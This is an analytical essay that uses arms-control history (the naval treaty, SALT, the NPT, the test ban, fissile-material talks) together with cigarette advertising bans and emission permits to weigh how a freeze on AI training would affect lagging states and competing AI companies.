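Historians still disagree about who gained from the treaty. Maurer argues that the lower ratio hid a Japanese success because, with no strong American or British bases nearby, Japan dominated the western Pacific without paying for the eight-eight fleet. The American critic of 1922 also thought that the quarrel over ratios had distracted attention from Japan's real gains. Kanji saw the same treaty terms as Anglo-American coercion. Tomosaburo dismissed this as fantasy. He had decided to accept before the bargaining began, which makes it hard to tell whether he was coerced or made a sensible calculation about money.

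The United States mainly sacrificed future naval strength. The 15 older ships it scrapped predated the Delaware, which entered service in 1910, and it kept its 18 best finished battleships. It gave up the superiority that 618,000 tons of new ships would have brought, but Congress might not have paid to complete all of them, let alone to run them and build the bases they needed. Hughes therefore secured limits on two rivals by giving up a lead that the United States might never have fully achieved.

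The American lead still had some value. The hulls existed, some of them were mostly built, and British and Japanese leaders took seriously the threat that the United States would build more. By 1936 Norman Davis, an American negotiator, was complaining that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a promise of political stability that Japan had broken.

Ernest May explains in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that judgements of the treaty's longer-term effects have changed with the times. In their 1940 history, Harold and Margaret Sprout credited the treaty with preventing an arms race but thought it had relied too much on goodwill. In the 1970s Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, stressed that limits on battleships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the naval limits helped slow British and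 American rearmament in the 1930s.

For about a decade, the treaty seems to have done what its negotiators could reasonably expect. It stopped a race that none of the three governments wanted to pay for. It could not remove the conflict over China or make Japanese officers content with a permanent 60% ratio. Krasner's finding that states reopen the rules when power shifts fits the later disputes well, although Japan's demand for equality owed at least as much to domestic politics as to any real gain in power relative to the United States.

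### From battleships to data centres

An AI freeze, especially one that set a ratio for compute, would probably cause a dispute over unfinished data centres like the one over unfinished ships. Counting only working data centres would favour China more than also counting those under construction, because the American lead is probably even larger in new compute than in existing compute. Both governments could therefore ask for "existing strength" and mean very different ratios.

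Tomosaburo's reasoning also applies to any laggard that expects a richer rival to pull away, provided the limits actually constrain the leader. Chinese officials who expect to catch up have more reason to agree with Kanji.

Verification was much easier in 1921. Battleships were enormous and took years to build in known shipyards, so the treaty could rely on governments to report when they started and finished each one, without inspectors. Japan hid the firepower and armour of its Yamato-class battleships in the late 1930s, but a navy that broke the rules still needed years to build a new ship, which gave its rivals time to respond. In Gan's model, an AI laggard that secretly resumed work late in a pause could catch up within months.

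Compute is also harder to count than tonnage. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is almost four times their lowest, whereas Hughes and Kato argued over a difference of one-sixth in Japan's allowance. Better access to the sites would narrow that range. But even an exact count would not keep capability fixed, because researchers can get more out of the same chips, and a thief can copy a model but could not have copied a finished battleship.

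The politics of funding also differ. Hughes could trade away future ships partly because Congress did not want to buy them. Private companies now provide much of the money for American AI, so a president who offered to stop would be giving up a lead that investors are already paying to extend.

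## Nuclear limits and the states that were behind

Hughes and Kato could compare battleships by weight, but nuclear forces have no common unit. A bomber, a submarine and a missile in a silo do different jobs, and a single missile can carry one warhead or ten. Governments negotiating nuclear limits therefore argued about both the terms and who was ahead. After the Baruch Plan failed, they tried to freeze missile numbers, whole arsenals, the list of nuclear powers, test explosions and the production of bomb material.

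### Unequal missile numbers in SALT I

The United States first proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range nuclear weapons in January 1964, when it was well ahead. The proposal made no progress, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet Union, which had backed down against a much stronger opponent in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was building up its forces. OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, explains that the United States entered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) because the two sides had reached rough parity. Serious talks about a freeze therefore came after the laggard had caught up.

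The talks ran from November 1969 to May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement. It froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, for five years. Bombers were left out:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine missiles allowed, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
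| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |

The Soviet missile figures include launchers under construction. The United States was building no land-based launchers, so counting unfinished weapons now favoured the Soviet Union, although it had favoured the United States in 1921.

The Soviet Union had 38% more missile launchers than the United States at signing, and 18% more launchers and bombers combined. The United States had more warheads because it was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that can each hit a different target. MIRVs would roughly double the number of warheads on its Minuteman missiles, to about 2,100, without adding launchers.

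In briefing notes published by the National Security Archive, the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested comparing the agreement with what would happen without one. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, but the agreement held it to 62. The United States could not deploy a new type of submarine before 1978 and had no plans for more land-based missiles. The freeze stopped part of the Soviet build-up and did not restrict MIRVs, the main American programme.

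The worked example relies on the same comparison, which depends on guessing what the rival would otherwise have built. Kissinger's staff admitted that the Soviet Union might not have planned any more land-based missiles. A 1972 critique reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) pointed out that the argument also ignored missile levels when the talks began. A freeze in 1969 would have left the two countries about equal in land-based missiles, but by the time they agreed, the Soviet Union had about 500 more.

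Soviet negotiators thought their own side was at a disadvantage. They wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have included American aircraft in Europe but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. In a statement attached to FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the Soviets also argued that their higher submarine limit only partly made up for the submarines of America's allies and for America's overseas submarine bases. The United States rejected this claim.

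Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, thought the agreement left the United States behind. He gave more weight to Soviet land-based missiles than to the American lead in bombers and submarines. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

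Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) shows that Jackson's definition of equality changed during the debate. On 3 August he wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to have equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. On 11 August he wanted to take account of throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, in which the Soviet Union was well ahead. By September he was counting bombers too. Kissinger later listed four possible meanings of equality: equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, and equal ability to destroy the other country.

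Jackson's amendment was about the next treaty, and only two senators voted against the 1972 agreements. In their statement, the Soviets accepted the submarine numbers only for the agreement's five-year term. Both sides tolerated terms for five years that they did not want to make permanent, which fits Fearon's argument that shorter agreements are easier to reach.

The Soviet Union was much less willing to freeze MIRVs, where it was clearly behind. In May 1973 American negotiators received instructions to seek a freeze that would allow MIRVs on land-based missiles only if they had been flight-tested before 1 July. The United States had about 350 such missiles, while the Soviet Union had none and did not carry out a successful test until August. Soviet negotiators made no substantive counter-offer that summer, and in October they proposed that each side could put MIRVs on part of its force.

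In November 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. American officials had put the existing totals at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. The equal ceiling therefore let the Americans add about 200 and required the Soviets to remove about 100.

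The United States and the Soviet Union both dropped complaints to agree on equal ceilings. Belfer Center's *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* explains that the ceilings settled the disputes over throw-weight, American aircraft in Europe, and British and French submarines. But they were too high to slow the race much, and both countries added thousands of warheads under them. The US Senate never approved the SALT II treaty that followed in 1979.

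### Who was ahead in 1982

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She stressed that a freeze would preserve the existing parity between them and open the way to deep cuts, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. By the spring of 1982 about 170 members of Congress supported a freeze.

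At a news conference on 31 March 1982, President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which would make a freeze dangerous for the United States. The Texas Observer (1982) cited the Defense Department's annual report against him. That report came from the outgoing Carter administration, so it was not an admission by Reagan's officials, but they had no secret count that settled the matter.

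Which side was behind depended on which weapons were counted. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States was stronger in submarines and bombers. In a speech reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option*, Reagan put the Soviet advantage in medium-range weapons at about six to one. Soviet officials included American aircraft and the British and French forces in their count, and said the two sides were already in balance.

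The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* also pointed to trends, arguing that the Soviet Union had been racing for a decade while the United States cut back. President Reagan was now paying for a new bomber and a new land-based missile, and NATO was preparing to put American medium-range missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. A freeze would have stopped all of these. In his *Address on Defense* (1983), Reagan argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up, and that the Soviets would have no reason to accept cuts if the United States could not catch up.

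American leaders defended an unequal freeze in 1972 and opposed one in 1982 that many experts thought was roughly equal. In 1972 the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not, but in 1982 a freeze would have interrupted new American weapons programmes. A government's attitude to a freeze may therefore depend more on what it is about to build than on what it already has. By that reasoning, the American companies with the largest data centres under construction have the most to lose from a freeze on compute, even though they are ahead.

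Jackson also returned to the subject and, with Senator John Warner, proposed a freeze at equal and much lower levels, which meant that the cuts would come first. Reagan said in a radio address that he likewise wanted reductions that led to equal and verifiable limits (Reagan 1982). Voters in several states approved freeze resolutions in November 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding one in May 1983, but the movement declined after Reagan announced his missile-defence programme and won re-election. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched medium-range missiles. Because the limit was zero for both, the Soviet Union, which had more missiles, had to destroy more than twice as many as the United States.

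### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, treats states unequally. Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by just over two years. Every other state that joined had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Because the date had already passed, no state could qualify by rushing through a test.

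When the UN General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, four countries opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The abstainers included India, Argentina and Brazil, which had nuclear ambitions. France also abstained, even though the cut-off date favoured it, and neither France nor China joined until 1992. Argentina and Brazil joined later that decade. About 190 countries are now members, which makes the NPT by far the most widely accepted of the unequal nuclear agreements.

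States without nuclear weapons received two promises in return for giving up the bomb. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other countries to help them develop it if they can. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Some proposals for AI borrow this exchange.

Governments have largely kept the promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and many more use nuclear methods in medicine and farming. But supplier countries restrict exports of equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, because it can also make material for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't clearly define how far the right to civilian technology extends, and this ambiguity has been central to the dispute over Iran's programme.

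The nuclear-weapon states have kept the NPT's disarmament promise only in part. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made most of those cuts, after the end of the Cold War made such large arsenals unnecessary. Article VI of the treaty sets no deadline, and the Interim Agreement of 1972 cited it but still allowed both sides to add warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The NPT's members could not agree on a substantive final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022 (United Nations, 2026).

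The nuclear powers' poor record on disarmament under Article VI has not led to mass withdrawal from the treaty, which suggests that disarmament was not most members' main aim. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. The treaty left members without the bomb weaker than the five nuclear powers, but they were probably safer than they would have been in a world with 25, especially if their neighbours and rivals of similar strength had also given up the option. West Germany and Japan had American protection as well.

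India, with a nuclear-armed China next door, had no such protection. It tested a device in 1974, too late to join as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended, its members made it permanent. Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* quotes India's foreign minister as saying that year that the balance of responsibilities between the two groups "was never honoured".

### The last tests before the test ban

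Arundhati Ghose was India's lead negotiator on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Before the treaty, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, France about 200, China fewer than 50 and India one.

France carried out its last six nuclear tests in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. President Jacques Chirac said they would provide data for computer simulations of explosions, so that France would not need to test again. China tested on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium that began the next day. Both then signed the test ban treaty. Testing before the deadline may have made the ban easier for them to accept, and was not a sign that they intended to reject it.

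India, which in 1954 had been the first country to propose a test ban, objected that the treaty let the most advanced programmes continue in other ways. India wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the main prohibition, Outlook India reported. The ban would then also have covered laboratory experiments and computer simulation. These methods favour countries with long testing records, because scientists need data from real explosions to check their simulations. India had conducted only one test, so it had very little of this data.

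India also wanted the five nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and they refused. According to the Acronym Institute, India tabled three papers early in 1996 that linked the treaty to such a timetable and sought to prevent new kinds of weapons. Rumours were already circulating that India was preparing a test of its own. Its principles and its interest in keeping the option to test both gave it reason to oppose the treaty, so we can't tell from its diplomacy alone which mattered more.

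The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that had negotiated the text, works by consensus, so India could block the text there. Other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 10 September 1996. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. India carried out several tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

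The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 (United Nations, 1999), although it would have preserved the country's lead in test data, the largest in the world. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small explosions and worried that old warheads might become unreliable without testing. The treaty is still not in force, but most governments have observed the ban anyway. North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1998 and 2025.

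### Pakistan and the stocks that already exist

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials in nuclear weapons, are usually the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing them for weapons. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian diplomat who drafted the mandate, left countries free to argue about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, and the talks have never got beyond that dispute. In 2009 the conference adopted a work programme that included negotiations on the ban, but Pakistan then blocked them.

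Pakistan objects that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would leave India permanently ahead. In October 2025 it told a UN meeting that such a ban would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" because it would exclude existing stocks, which could produce thousands of new weapons. It called the proposal "cost-free" for its supporters, who would give up only production they no longer needed. Four of the five NPT nuclear powers have already stopped producing fissile material for weapons.

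Pakistan proposes a treaty that covers existing stocks as well as new production. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, had earlier called for nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their stocks entirely, on the principle that all countries have a right to equal security, Dawn reported. A treaty that included existing stocks would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to work out how much material each country had made over several decades.

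The size of India's lead depends on what one counts. Outside estimates in 2025 put India's arsenal at around 180 warheads and Pakistan's at around 170. The lead is larger if one includes the plutonium from India's power reactors that is not under international inspection. India says this plutonium is for its civilian programme, but Pakistan counts it as potential bomb material. Pakistan also complains about foreign nuclear cooperation with India, which lets India import uranium for power stations and keep more of its own for weapons.

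India's position on nuclear limits has changed with its relative strength. In 1996, when it was among the countries behind, it opposed a test ban that preserved the leaders' advantages. It now supports negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which would leave Pakistan at a similar disadvantage. Japan had made a similar switch on naval limits by the Geneva talks of 1927.

China could become another objector. CISS (2026), a research centre in Pakistan, reports that the American representative at 2026 talks in Geneva said China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The United States thinks China might reach nuclear parity with it in four or five years. If so, a production ban would benefit the United States more now than later, and China would have reason to delay.

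In August 2026 Pakistan took over the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Pakistan Assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). The presidency gives Pakistan some influence over the agenda, but like every member it already had a veto.

### What makes a lower position acceptable

Countries that accepted a permanently lower position mostly got security or technology in return, and most NPT members got both. India and Pakistan each faced a nuclear-armed rival and stayed out of the treaty, because no one offered a guarantee that would compensate for giving up the bomb or falling further behind. The temporary inequalities of SALT I needed less compensation, partly because each side thought it had advantages that the agreement did not limit.

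China's decision to sign the test ban doesn't fit this pattern well. China had carried out fewer than a twentieth as many tests as the United States and received no obvious compensation for signing. One explanation is that a country needs only so many tests to build weapons that reliably deter an attack, so being far behind in tests may not matter much. A Chinese government that thought it needed only "good enough" AI might accept a freeze for the same reason. But if it thought the country leading in AI could disable its defences, it would find a permanent gap much harder to accept.

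South Africa went further, dismantling its six completed bombs and joining the NPT in 1991 without receiving a large payment or gaining a new ally. The withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the end of the Cold War had reduced the threats it faced, and its white minority government was preparing to give up power. Security seems to have mattered here too, but it came from these changes rather than from the treaty.

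In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, over which it never had full operational control, in return for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A laggard offered security in return for an AI freeze would have good reason to ask for something the leader could not later take back.

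In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against trading with countries that refuse full inspections. India had rejected the NPT and tested weapons, yet it gained access to much of the civilian technology that others had received for giving up the bomb. Pakistan has asked for similar treatment but has not received it. The exemption may have been worth it to the United States as a way to improve relations with India, but it gave future laggards evidence that they can gain by holding out.

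## How a training freeze would shift market position among AI companies

An AI company would judge a freeze mainly by its effect on revenue and costs. It can't ask for the security guarantees that led some countries to give up nuclear weapons. If a freeze banned training any model stronger than today's best, companies would still sell AI, but they would lose their usual way of winning customers, which is to release a better model.

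Which companies gain from a training freeze depends heavily on whether a company may release a stronger model it has already trained, and whether companies that are behind may train up to the existing best. Such a rule leaves both questions open.

### What companies would compete on

Price would matter more during a freeze. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, and this gap had not measurably changed since 2023. The gap is smaller at the top of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored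 three points lower on an index of ability.

Open-weight models are cheap partly because several hosts often compete to sell the same one, whereas a closed model usually has one price list. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 421 paid models for 90 days and counted 732 price changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Only 6% of closed models changed price. Their owners have been able to hold prices while improving the models, and a freeze would stop those improvements.

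Companies could also move chips from training to serving customers. That would shorten waits, loosen usage limits or let a model work longer on each problem, which often improves its answers. A company with plenty of compute could therefore sell a better service without training a better model.

Large platforms can put AI into products that people already use. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 executives at large companies, which found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models but Microsoft dominated AI applications. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies want to direct each customer to a suitable model at a reasonable price. Both have invested in OpenAI and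 Anthropic, so they would gain if either did well.

Specialised tuning would become more valuable too. A company can adapt an existing model to a job such as reading insurance claims by training it briefly on examples. With an open-weight model, customers can do this themselves and keep their data in-house. The freeze would need to limit tuning, because enough of it could make a model stronger.

The importance of reputation and habit is harder to predict. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* attributes OpenAI's lead to its early start, trusted brand and fit with software that businesses already use. But those advantages have not protected it well against better models. In a 2024 survey quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% to 34% while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24%, as some customers switched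 to an Anthropic model that had become the best available.

Anthropic kept gaining on OpenAI, whose lead shrank from 41 percentage points to eight in the year to March 2026, according to a survey reported in SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?* By May, Anthropic was ahead by 41% to 39% among American businesses that pay through Ramp, an expenses company, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). The two sources cover different customers, so their figures don't form a single series. Still, a freeze in March 2025 would have removed much of what let Anthropic catch up. It would not have stopped all switching, because customers in the 2024 survey cited security (46%) and price (44%) as reasons slightly more often than performance (42%).

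### Who gains under each version

The table compares three versions of the freeze. In the last one, companies may train up to the level of the best released model, but stronger models stay unreleased.

| Company | Training stops, but stronger models may be released | Release stops too | Others may catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Loses first place | Gains most | Loses much of its price premium |
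| Stronger unreleased model | Gains most | Can't sell its best model | Same, and faces more rivals |
| Large platform with a weaker model | Resells others' models | Same | Gains most |
| Start-up below the frontier | Specialises | Same | Reaches the line, but prices are falling |
| Open-weight developer | Stays cheaper but behind | Same | Gains users, though perhaps little revenue |
| Chipmaker | Loses training orders | Same | Keeps some of them |

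If companies may still release models they have already trained, the company with the strongest unreleased model would take first place, and nobody could train a better one to displace it. Siegler noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back. A ban on release would instead protect the company with the best model on the market, because a company with a stronger unreleased model could use it only internally.

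A platform gains most from a freeze that lets laggards catch up, because its customers have less reason to look elsewhere once its model is about as good as the leader's. If it can't catch up, it has to resell the leader's model, and the leader may raise the price. A start-up gains less from catching up because, by the time it reached the leader's level, several companies would be selling models of the same quality, and it would lack their customers and reputation. It may do better to tune an open-weight model for a narrow market.

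Open-weight developers pay to train a model, but hosts that paid nothing towards it can sell access to it. These developers may do well only if they also run a popular hosting service or, like some platforms, profit from something else that cheap AI helps to sell.

How much a freeze would hurt chipmakers depends largely on how fast demand for AI is growing. If half of an AI company's chips do training and research, and a freeze moves them all to serving customers, the company doubles its capacity to serve customers without buying more chips. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses' spending on deploying AI more than quadrupled in a year to $177 billion. At that rate, demand would use up the extra capacity in about six months. But Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. At that rate, using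 up the extra capacity would take three and a half years. That is probably an overestimate, because falling prices mean that use grows faster than spending, but chipmakers might still fear a freeze even if nobody restricted their sales.

### A revenue example

In a hypothetical market, customers use 100 units of AI a month. The leader sells 30 units at $4 each. A rival with a stronger unreleased model sells 20 at $3, a platform sells 20 at $2, and hosts of open-weight models sell 30 at $1. Total revenue is $250, of which the leader gets $120, or 48%.

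In this hypothetical example, everyone keeps the same customers and prices if training and release both stop. If the rival is allowed to release its stronger model, it takes ten units from the leader and raises its price to $4, while the leader cuts its price to $3. If everyone is allowed to catch up, the price of closed models falls to $1.50 and cheaper AI raises total use to 150 units. The leader and its rival then sell as much as before, while the platform and the hosts double their sales.

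| | Training and release stop | Rival releases its model | Everyone catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 48% | 24% | 23% |
| Rival | 24% | 48% | 15% |
| Platform | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| Open-weight hosts | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| Total revenue | $250 | $250 | $195 |

Without a freeze on training and release, the rival would have released its model and the leader's share would have dropped to 24%, at least until its next release. The freeze therefore leaves the leader with about twice the share it could otherwise have expected, even though its sales don't change. The rival loses heavily because it can't release its model.

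When everyone catches up, the leader still sells 30 units, but its revenue falls from $120 to $45. Customers gain most from this version because they get 50% more AI for less money. The result depends on the assumed prices. If the leader's reputation let it charge $2.50 instead of $1.50 without losing sales, its revenue would be $75.

### Imitators and data-centre bills

A freeze may thus help a leading company's rivals more than the company itself. Mozilla observes that the gap of about four months between open-weight and closed models "resets every release cycle". If a freeze allowed catching up, the gap would not reset. Imitators would catch up in less than half a year at their recent pace, or somewhat later if diffusion slowed as it does in Gan's model.

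Even a ban on all training might not preserve the leader's premium. Customers who expect a better model every few months have little reason to test which of their tasks a cheaper model could do, but a long freeze would give them time to do so. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models can already handle tasks that take a person up to about eight hours, so many customers may find that they don't need the leader's model.

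Some customers have already moved to open-weight models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that these models handled 56% of tokens in August on a service run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026) reports that their share on OpenRouter rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, and that their average price is a quarter of that of closed models. At that price, 71.7% of tokens would account for only about 39% of spending. Developers use these services partly because they make it easy to switch models, so both token shares probably overstate how far the whole market has moved.

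The leader's costs would fall much more slowly than its prices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Much of this is committed for years. The total is nearly three times Menlo Ventures' figure for a year of business spending on AI across all suppliers. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) calls its losses enormous.

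Suppose the leader in the example owes $50 a month for data centres whether or not it uses them. Before the freeze, it has $70 left after paying this bill. Once everyone has caught up, it is $5 short, before it pays for staff or anything else. It could rent out the chips it no longer needs for training, but its competitors would do the same, which would push rents down.

The leader would have some defences. If the rule limits only what a model can do, the leader could train a smaller model that matches its current best and costs less to run. It would also save on research. But a company that borrowed or signed contracts because it expected much better models might prefer to keep racing, as might its investors, even if it would be first in a frozen market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is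 tied to expectations about AI.

### The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

On 2 January 1971, a federal law took cigarette advertisements off American television and radio. Like a training freeze, it took away the companies' main means of competing but let them keep selling. *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979) reports that six companies had over 99% of the market and competed mostly by persuading smokers to change brands. No company could safely stop advertising alone, but all of them could save money by stopping together.

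In 1969 the chairman of the cigarette industry's executive committee told the Senate that the companies would take their advertisements off the air by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. A stockbroker had estimated that a ban in 1968 would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds, the largest company, and by over 60% at Liggett & Myers and Lorillard, two of the smallest. The companies' advertising costs fell by $80 million in 1971. The ban also ended the anti-smoking advertisements that broadcasters had been required to carry, which Doron thinks was a large part of its appeal to the companies.

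Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, treated the ban as a natural experiment and compared measures of competition before and after it. Before the ban, the leading brands had been losing market share and the industry had been becoming less concentrated. Afterwards, the leading brands' shares stabilised, concentration increased and profit margins rose. Eckard concluded that the ban had reduced competition, as one would expect if advertising had mainly helped challengers.

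The study covers one industry in one country, and the end of the anti-smoking advertisements could also explain some of the higher profits. Studies of tobacco share prices have produced conflicting evidence on whether investors expected the companies to gain. The companies' ranking also still changed after the ban. Marlboro had become the best-selling American cigarette by 1976, according to CSTS, a research centre on tobacco at the University of Alabama. Its maker, Philip Morris, had got round the ban by sponsoring televised motor races and tennis tournaments. Liggett, which the stockbroker had expected to gain a lot, had little more than 2% of the market by 1980.

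The savings also faded. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* finds that the industry's advertising spending passed its old level within five years. Companies that can't compete in one way often spend more on others, and AI companies might likewise put the money they save on training into discounts and sales staff.

Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, used a stronger design. Across 64 countries, it compared those that adopted an advertising ban between 2001 and 2017 with those that already had one or never adopted one. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Four equal companies score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a monopoly scores 1. Bans raised the index by 0.06 from an average of 0.44. Mirza attributes this to companies relying on the goodwill they have already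 built up, which small companies have less of.

But Mirza found no effect in developed countries, and little or none from bans that covered only a few kinds of advertising. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* finds that older cereal brands gained and newer ones lost in Quebec, which banned advertising to children.

This evidence supports the view that well-known AI companies would keep customers more easily under a freeze, but it is weaker evidence about their profits. Cigarette makers had little room to cut prices, and new companies found it hard to enter without national advertising, whereas an AI leader would face open-weight models at a fraction of its price. A training freeze is also more like Mirza's limited bans than the comprehensive ones, because it leaves companies many other ways to compete.

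### Emission permits and fishing quotas

Governments that limit pollution or fishing have to decide how to divide what they still allow. They often use grandfathering, as Hughes did with battleships. The European Union requires companies in its carbon market to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and for years it gave industrial companies most of theirs free. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, reports that free permits have covered over 90% of industrial emissions.

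Free permits can increase a company's profits because the company can raise its prices to reflect what the permits would sell for. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide trades at €20, and a factory emits one tonne for each tonne of steel it makes. Each tonne of steel uses up a permit the company could have sold, so the company treats the €20 as a cost. If competition allows it to add half of this to the price, it earns €10 more per tonne of steel, although it paid nothing for the permit.

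CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* (2021) estimated the extra profits that 15 industries in 19 countries made from the EU's emissions trading system between 2008 and 2019. The estimate combines gains from raising prices, surplus permits and cheap foreign carbon credits. Bruegel gives the total as €26 billion to €46 billion. The range is wide because researchers can't directly observe how much of a price rise comes from permits.

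Companies usually need far fewer free permits to protect their profits than they ask for. Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, simulated an American carbon market and found that giving away less than 15% of the permits would generally prevent a loss of profits. Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, in *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations*, showed that in industries with a few large companies, the share of initial emissions that free permits must cover to preserve total profits is no larger than the Herfindahl index. Four equal companies would therefore need free permits for at most 25% of their emissions.

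Governments also find free permits hard to withdraw. The EU introduced them as a temporary measure, but its auditors' report, *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), found that they still made up over 40% of all permits. In 2023 the EU decided to phase them out by 2034 for industries protected by its carbon border tax. The European Commission has since proposed giving those industries four more years, according to *Era of European industry free lunches needs to stop* (2026), a criticism of the plan by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch.

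Grandfathering is common in fisheries. Under a catch-share system, regulators set a total catch and divide it among fishers, who can usually sell or lease their shares. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, from UHERO at the University of Hawaii, describes a database of the world's major systems, of which about 54% allocated shares solely by past catches and 91% did so at least in part. Only 3% held auctions and 6% gave equal shares. Owners can come to see their shares as permanent, and *Fair Shares?* (2026), from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, criticises American shareholders for mistaking a privilege for a property right.

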